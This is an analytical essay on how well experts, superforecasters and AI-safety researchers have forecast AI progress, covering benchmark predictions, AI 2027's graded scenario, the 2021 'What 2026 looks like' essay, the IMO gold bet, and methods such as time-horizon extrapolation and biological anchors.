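Cautious forecasters also score well when rare events don't happen, but this is very little evidence of skill. If superforecasters give a catastrophe a 1% chance of happening within a year and experts give it 5%, a year without one favors the superforecasters by only 1.04 to 1. After 20 independent questions like this with no catastrophe, the ratio would be only about 2.3 to 1. The tournament's near-tie is therefore little help in judging which group is right about disasters.

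### What the expert panel has got wrong since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and asks it new questions every month or so. At launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Of the industry members, 20 worked at one of five leading AI companies.

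The institute found hardly any difference between the forecasts of different types of expert, such as computer scientists and economists. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Technical knowledge therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement about AI. When experts and superforecasters differed, the experts again tended to expect more progress.

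The forecasts have already proved too low on three of the four questions below. On the fourth, the time-horizon question, AI had nearly reached the forecast level with more than seven months to go.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
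| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Because these forecasts were checked before their date, the misses so far are bound to be ones that underestimated progress. Todd's own median forecast for frontier AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of the year, may still turn out too high. But some of the misses are large. AI reached the level forecast for FrontierMath a year early, at the end of 2025.

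LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost immediately. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one when the survey began, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each extra problem adds nearly seven percentage points, so the score can change sharply, but experts had still expected models to take five years to solve five problems. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and puts the actual figure for the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight of the 15.

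The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. For most of that period, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implied a doubling about every seven months. Three days before the survey closed, the research organization METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, which doubled the longest time horizon to just over three hours.

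The experts also gave 2030 as the median date for an eight-hour time horizon. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two medians together imply that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to between two and three years. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people. But a slowdown that sharp would need an explanation, and the experts seem to be repeating the pattern from 2022, when forecasters accepted recent progress and then assumed it would soon slow.

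Superforecasters gave 2028 for the same milestone, two years earlier than the experts. The two groups also moved closer on AI's likely impact by 2040, which the panel rated in 2025 and again in 2026 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. A safety researcher who still assumes that superforecasters expect slower progress than experts may be relying on an old result.

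### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd's review in October 2026 compared how these groups and company leaders had done over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

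Ranking the groups by how bullish they were gives the same order. When progress is fast, the people who expect the most will nearly always score best, so eighteen months of it can't show whether they understand AI or are simply optimists. Company leaders weren't answering the panel's questions, so their place in the ranking depends on which of their public statements you count.

Todd was more bullish than most but still underestimated some of the progress. Of the numbers in the March 2025 article on AGI by 2030, Todd considers about three on track and three or four too slow. Three of Todd's five forecasts for the panel fell within the stated ranges, and the other two were much too slow. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open math problem by December 2027, assuming that finding new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

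Todd also blames a mistake about percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and while scores are low, the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Forecasters who think in percentage points will see a benchmark score rise from 2% to 4% and conclude that little is happening. Todd says that correcting this mistake and trusting the faster recent trend made later forecasts more accurate. Superforecasters could also make both corrections without inside knowledge of AI.

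### When the panel is the judge

Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. On the same assumption, the superforecasters' median was 2047. The three-year difference is trivial given how wide the ranges are.

The panel decides whether AGI exists, which lets the institute settle a question that has no obvious judge, but respondents must then predict their colleagues' opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2040.

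An earlier question of this type caused a dispute. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expect no votes for that scenario. Both could answer 23%, though only the second thinks rapid progress is possible. By early December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects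 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and respondents had no option for less progress than that. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered slower worlds, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Respondents who disagree that much about the present may give the same answer about 2030 for very different reasons. The correction doesn't affect the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores, because those don't depend on a vote.

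### Disagreements that a good record doesn't settle

In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy, measured on 38 resolved questions, and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. A modest correlation could have gone undetected, since 38 questions give only a noisy measure of skill. But the tournament doesn't show that more accurate forecasters are either more or less worried about AI.

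*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views on long-run threats. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. An ordinary record on near-term questions is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust the same person's view of 2100. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

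One of the tournament's questions asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

A pilot study that METR published in August 2025 with the Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to identifying where the two groups disagree. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Progress would count as having tripled in speed if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

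The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the disagreement about speed disappeared once both groups assumed the same capability. Good results on day-long research tasks had little effect, because many participants already expected AI to complete such tasks by 2027.

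The two groups still disagreed about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The experts generally took a threefold speedup to mean that AGI had arrived, while many superforecasters doubted that even AGI would overcome the physical obstacles and human resistance to such changes.

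The pilot had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians don't mean much. But it suggests that if AI starts completing month-long research projects better than people do, superforecasters would move most of the way to the experts' view of how fast AI will improve. They would probably still need evidence about energy, industry and how governments respond before they agreed with the experts about how that improvement would affect the world.

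## The safety community's own forecasting record

People who work on AI risk have published many forecasts with numbers and dates, so anyone can check their record too. Some of their recent forecasts of AI capabilities were too fast and others too slow, while superforecasters and most experts have nearly always underestimated progress. The safety community has been worse at predicting how companies, voters and governments would react to AI than at predicting capabilities.

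### A survey about 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. It recruited mostly through X and its newsletter, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters thought HLMI had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. These views are fairly common in the safety community, so the survey is a reasonable test of its forecasts, though not a random sample of its members.

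Participants forecast the best score on five benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
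| FrontierMath | Extremely hard math problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of each task's starting code and 1 matches a strong human solution. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. AI improved a bit over half as much as expected on SWE-bench Verified and 1.7 times as much as expected on Cybench.

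The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that forecasts made after the announcement were generally more bullish. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. These errors roughly cancelled, so the overall median was close to the final result.

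Forecasters' stated reasons help explain the other misses. Some who guessed too low on Cybench had reasoned from how hard the tasks looked, without extending the trend. Others expected labs to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that's good at hacking competitions would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected rapid progress because labs optimize for that benchmark and scores usually rise quickly in the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks those were good arguments and can't fully explain why the score stopped near 81%.

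The results on the five benchmarks that year weren't independent, since the same models set many of the records. Also, no separate group of superforecasters answered the same questions. Still, the median forecast was too high on one benchmark and too low on two, whereas nearly all the earlier errors underestimated the pace of progress.

### Short and long timelines scored about equally

People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 forecast faster benchmark progress than people who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. On a scale where higher scores are better, the short-timelines group averaged −0.014 and the long-timelines group averaged 0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Forecasting faster progress probably improved scores on Cybench and OSWorld and lowered them on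 SWE-bench Verified.

A good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks isn't much reason to adopt somebody's AGI timelines. Two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who had a median of around 2031 for AGI, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it will take several decades. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark progress shows about progress towards human-level AI. Evidence about whether high-scoring models can do long, messy projects would be more useful here than another year of scores on trend, which wouldn't settle the question.

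The survey provides little evidence about how well people with very long timelines forecast. Half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "long" group expected it by 2040. The comparison was mostly between people who expected HLMI within five years and people who expected it within 15. Somebody who expects it in 2070 might have done much worse or better.

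### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They used a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is the actual pace of progress divided by the pace in the scenario. If AI took nine months to reach a level that the scenario had it reaching in six, the multiplier would be 0.67. They grouped the measurable predictions into categories, combined the results, and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75% after a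 preliminary look at newer data.

The original grading also contains a different 75%, which is the mean pace when averaging over individual predictions instead of categories. The median by that method was 84%. The authors thought this method was a worse indicator because it gives more weight to any category that happens to contain many predictions. The choice matters because a pace of 84% would mean the scenario was only slightly too fast.

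With a multiplier of 65%, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace, but the authors expect growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow. In February they put the adjusted dates at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

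SWE-bench Verified was one of the slow areas. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The speedup that AI gives to AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was also behind the forecast. This was mainly because the authors had overestimated the speedup in early 2025, when they were writing, so their later estimate for the end of the year was close to their original estimate for the start.

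OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, except perhaps for the largest single training run, which the authors guess hadn't grown substantially since GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The time-horizon prediction shows how much discretion the graders had. METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' original model. But the graph they published in 2025 contained an error and showed a faster trajectory, and the time horizon grew at only 0.66 times that pace. The first number is the better measure of the model's accuracy, but for anyone who planned around the published graph, progress was slower than forecast.

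Self-grading is better than no grading, especially when the graders publish a spreadsheet of every prediction. These graders did, and they concluded that they had predicted progress that was too fast. But the same few people were also involved in much of the other evidence. Lifland co-founded AI Digest, commented on a draft of Epoch AI's analysis of its survey, and helped check an evaluation of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions. An outside group that regraded everything might reach similar numbers, but nobody seems to have done this for AI 2027.

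The scenario also wasn't a median forecast. According to a note added in November 2025, its authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. This is normal for this type of forecast, because advanced AI might take many decades but can't arrive in the past. The distribution therefore has a long tail toward later dates, which pulls the median later than the peak.

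*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts compiled by the researcher Jessica Taylor (jessicata), gives 2028 as the authors' rough median in April 2025 for AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineers. That year runs from 33 to 45 months after the scenario's publication. The scenario reaches roughly the same point in 21 months, so the median implies 47–64% of the scenario's pace. Actual progress, at 65% and then 75%, was slightly faster than that. The comparison is crude, since the later steps may be harder than the early ones, but it suggests that the authors' real forecast did better than their scenario, and that people who treated the scenario as the forecast expected these capabilities too early.

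By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation had moved to 2029. That spring, the AI Futures Project updated towards shorter timelines again.

### Predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, published new predictions in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. They included ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. Cotra gave five of them about an 80% chance each and the other five about a 20% chance each.

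*hurtling through 2026 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026)* scores these as of mid-August. Of the likelier tasks, AI had clearly managed to play a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and to solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Math Olympiad, and it had probably managed to make a simple story-based video game. Of the less likely tasks, it had arguably produced math good enough for a top journal, although Cotra noted that a model might not explain its results well enough to write the paper. It was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

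The tally alone doesn't really support Cotra's conclusion that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. The stated probabilities imply five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they came at an even rate. Two clear successes and two arguable ones fit that quite well. The stronger evidence is that math progress was far ahead of the forecast, and that Cotra's median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon (at a 50% success rate) by the end of 2026 already looked too low in early March.

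Several people whose views Cotra respects thought these predictions were too bullish when Cotra made them. Cotra had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks in the 2025 survey, but simply lowering the 2026 forecasts to correct for that would have made them worse. The direction of one year's errors isn't enough to show a lasting bias.

### What Kokotajlo predicted in 2021

The most admired forecast from the safety community is probably *What 2026 looks like (Kokotajlo, 2021)*, which came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026.

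He correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then teams of agents that check one another's work. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A reader of one review suggested comparing this with xAI's Grok-2, which used about 3 × 10²⁵. By that comparison, he was off by less than a factor of two.

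Spicer's *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) grades 35 predictions that *What 2026 looks like* made for 2022 to 2024, and finds 19 fully correct. The share fell each year, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. Spicer thought that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and that the essay was slightly too pessimistic about capabilities.

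Spicer spent about an hour grading the predictions and mostly relied on intuition. He thought the prediction that AI hype would begin to fade in 2024 was clearly off, but one reader thought it was exactly right. The 35 predictions also varied a lot in difficulty. Nobody has graded a comparable 2021 essay by someone else, so it's hard to know whether 19 out of 35 is remarkable, although few people were predicting chains of thought and AI agents at the time. People also remember the essay partly because so much of it came true, which makes it weaker evidence than a forecast chosen in advance.

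Kokotajlo reviewed the essay in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He says he reasoned from existing technology to the obvious next step, and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He also got an important mechanism wrong, expecting AI agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal. Companies instead trained them on coding, math and web research problems. A researcher who relied on the essay would have started studying AI agents at a good time, but would have spent a lot of time studying how to train them on games.

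### The odds of an Olympiad gold

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on AI risk, disagreed about how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

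AI succeeded at the last opportunity, in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's Gemini had reached that standard. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model also reached gold level, but only Google had entered officially and had its result certified.

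Both researchers had thought a gold unlikely. The result favors Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, while a failure would have favored Christiano by only 1.1 to 1. Christiano's estimate was close to the 8.6% that domain experts gave in the 2022 tournament, and both researchers' estimates were well above the superforecasters' 2.3%. A play-money prediction market did better than any of them. It stood at 58% early on, but a commenter thought this was far too high and bet it down to 40%.

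Christiano also gave only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. In 2025 the models that reached gold level all failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. He was right that the hardest problems would take longer, but several AI systems got perfect scores just a year later.

The most useful part of Christiano's post may be his commitment to update. He wrote that a gold medal would be significant evidence for shorter timelines, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Forecasters rarely say in advance how a result would change their timelines. When they do, other people can learn at least something about the long-term forecast from a near-term question, which they couldn't do with the AI Digest survey.

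### Predictions that were too fast

Safety researchers have also made predictions that failed badly. Garfinkel's *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) lists several by Yudkowsky, including near-term extinction from nanotechnology and his own team being able to build AGI before 2010. Around the same period, Yudkowsky's best guess was that smarter-than-human AI would arrive between about 2008 and 2015.

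Garfinkel calls these examples cherry-picked, and Yudkowsky was very young when he made some of the forecasts. He has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. That seems a fair reason to give the forecasts less weight, but not to ignore them. They are evidence that a persuasive argument for imminent AI can be decades too early. Yudkowsky's record doesn't show a consistent bias, though, since twenty years later he gave only a 16% chance to the Olympiad result that happened.

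More recent examples come from jessicata's collection, which evaluates 11 predictions about 2025. Eight overestimated progress, including one that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The best score was 37.2%. Only one, Taylor's prediction that AI would still fail on a particular kind of word puzzle, clearly underestimated progress.

This is weak evidence about safety researchers, because the people quoted include Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive, the AI skeptic Gary Marcus (whose prediction was correct) and several pseudonymous accounts. Taylor also notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

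Some of these false predictions were also close. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but AI helped settle the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. McLau was less than a year early, while the median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 was almost 30 years late. McLau's mistake would have done much less harm to someone choosing a research agenda.

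### How wide the ranges were

A forecaster can have a good median and still be far too confident. In November 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine learning security, published about 30 questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). Respondents gave a probability for half of the questions and, for the other half, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini offered to email them each year from 2026 to 2030 about how their forecasts had held up. Anyone who came across the page could answer, anonymously by default, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about the safety community in particular.

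Some participants in the AI Digest survey gave ranges that they expected to contain the outcome 80% of the time. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges did, varying from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% did.

This isn't strong evidence that the safety community is well calibrated. Only a third to two-fifths of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Most benchmark scores that year also landed fairly near the median forecast, so even narrow ranges would often have contained them. A surprise like the 2021 MATH result would be a better test. Until there is one, it seems sensible to widen these forecasters' ranges somewhat, especially for anything other than benchmarks.

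### Economics, public opinion and politics

The revenue forecast was the survey's largest miss. The median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by about 3.4, which would have given nearly $22 billion from the correct starting figure. In proportional terms, the outdated number explains roughly half of the miss, and faster growth than expected explains the rest.

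Surprisingly, people so worried about AI underestimated how fast it would make money. Kokotajlo similarly underestimated its adoption. In 2021 he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

Kokotajlo was too optimistic about chip plants. His essay predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 as the industry opened many new plants. Spicer counted seven new plants between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. In the interview, Collier suggests that people with short timelines tend to underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo calls this a myth and notes that he didn't predict robots everywhere. One bad forecast about chip plants doesn't settle the disagreement, but it fits the tournament's results on hydrogen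 and carbon capture.

Participants in the AI Digest survey also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models, which depends on the company's decisions as well as the models themselves. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Many participants had doubted that AI could give a novice much useful help in making a weapon. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so forecasts for that category could not be scored.

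Participants overestimated how much public opinion would change. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%. Some participants predicted more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety concerns would attract a lot of attention.

In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, personalized feeds that sorted people into political bubbles, and eventually separate internets for different ideological groups. He says he "basically missed this", although AI did produce some propaganda. He isn't sure how large the effect has been, because bot farm operators don't publish their results.

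Nardo argues that, in general, forecasts of technical progress hold up and forecasts of politics, geopolitics and culture mostly don't. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralize its AI labs and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Nardo thinks the political forecasts fail because forecasters have no trend line to extend for questions such as how Democrats will think about AI risk or whether the US and China will negotiate. Nardo also thinks these questions now matter more, because politics will increasingly determine how AI develops.

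The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The predictions about propaganda, bubbles and separate internets all assumed that AI would be very good at influencing people and that powerful groups would use it to do so, so they should count as roughly one mistake. Kokotajlo also correctly predicted a clearly political event, US restrictions on chip exports to China, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he put this in mid-2024 and it happened in late 2022. Political questions also usually have less clear answers than benchmarks do, so it's harder to give anybody credit for getting them right.

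Even so, there's much less reason to trust these forecasters on politics than on capabilities. They have several good results on technical questions and very few on political ones, and predicting a time horizon well doesn't obviously help with an election or a treaty. A researcher could reasonably use the community's forecasts to decide when a technical problem will become urgent, but look elsewhere before assuming either that governments will respond in time or that they won't.

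## How trends are turned into dates for human-level AI

Readers can examine how a forecaster arrived at a date for human-level AI, even though nobody can score the forecast yet. Most recent forecasts use the same four steps. The forecaster measures a trend in AI progress, chooses the level that would count as human-level AI (or as an earlier milestone, such as fully automated coding), and extends the trend to that level. The forecaster then adjusts the date for things that could speed up or slow down progress, such as AI doing AI research or a shortage of chips.

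### A worked example

Many forecasters use METR's time horizons as the trend. If the time horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The wait until it reaches a required level H is therefore d × log₂(H/H₀) months.

In May 2026 the longest 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours. If AI can automate coding once its time horizon reaches one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. The table shows how long it would take to reach one work-year and three work-years at two doubling times.

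| Requirement | Doublings | 4-month doubling time | 5.5-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 51 months (August 2030) |
| Three work-years | 10.9 | 44 months (January 2030) | 60 months (May 2031) |

These dates don't account for the trend speeding up. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach one work-year in 25 months instead of 37.

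Tripling the requirement adds only six to nine months, but forecasters disagree about the requirement by much more than a factor of three. In the model behind *AI 2027*, one forecaster required a time horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland required ten years. The second is 80 times the first, which adds more than two years even at a four-month doubling time.

Past data can be used to test the first step, because METR has measured many models. Each new model shows whether the trend is continuing, which also tests the extrapolation a few months at a time. But past data can't show what time horizon is enough to automate coding, because no AI has done it. The final adjustments are mostly guesswork too, although researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

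Even the measured inputs are noisy. Mythos alone doubled the longest time horizon, which moved every date in the table one doubling time earlier.

### Dates before there were trends

People were predicting human-level AI long before they had time horizons to extrapolate. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a database of 95 such predictions. They concluded that experts' predictions contradicted each other considerably, and looked the same as those of non-experts and as old predictions that had already failed. However, AI Impacts warns that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the comparison with non-experts.

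The disagreement among the predictions is harder to dismiss. They span about a century, so many must be wrong by decades no matter when human-level AI arrives. Apart from the very oldest, earlier predictions were spread out in much the same way as later ones, which is weak evidence that forecasters weren't learning much from events.

Two popular explanations for bad predictions have less support. One is that people tend to predict a technology will arrive just before they're likely to die, but AI Impacts thinks this has little effect on AI forecasts. The other is Platt's Law, that people always predict AI is about 30 years away. AI Impacts found weak evidence that predictions cluster around 20 years away, but little evidence that a bias causes this.

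This history is a good reason to distrust dates based on intuition. It matters less for dates calculated from a measured trend, though those can be wrong for other reasons.

### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the most influential attempt to calculate a date. She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, which she defines in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, meaning it would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

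Cotra's trend was growth in the computing power available for training AI, with better algorithms counted as extra computing power. Cotra estimated the requirement from biology, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the estimate based on the human brain. An AI that did as much computation as a brain would have about 10¹⁵ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3. Training it would take about H × 10³⁰ operations, where H is the "horizon", the number of seconds before the AI gets feedback on how well it did. The horizon is about one second for playing a slot machine and perhaps ten years for starting a company.

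With a horizon of one day, the requirement is roughly 10³⁵ operations, a trillion times what GPT-3 needed. With a horizon of one year, it's several hundred times larger. Cotra also used other anchors, including all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. A weighted average of the anchors gave a median date in the early 2050s.

That date soon moved earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The main reasons for the change were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training AI on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI helping to improve AI to the model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043.

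In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argued that both dates now looked too late, mostly because of one bad input. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI later estimated that it had grown 10.7-fold a year. Roughly three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms, which had become about three times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times.

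Small differences in annual growth compound into large ones. Trillion-fold growth takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. This calculation simplifies the model, but the full model is also sensitive to the growth rate. When John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, he got 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, so algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system had become an easy task.

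Cotra had said that this was the least researched of the model's main components. By August 2022, a reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* had asked about newer data suggesting that efficiency was doubling every year.

### Was it only one bad input?

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the whole method was flawed. Multiplying several rough guesses works if each is off by a factor of about two, because some errors cancel, but it fails if one guess has no connection to reality. The essay's main example is the evolutionary anchor, in which nematodes (tiny worms) did more than 90% of the computation. It argues that averaging this anchor with more sensible ones hides the problem.

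Astral Codex Ten answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Using only the human brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. Including the worms therefore didn't cause the error, but the brain estimate could still be wrong. The requirement is as untested as it was in 2020, because AI hasn't reached the milestone.

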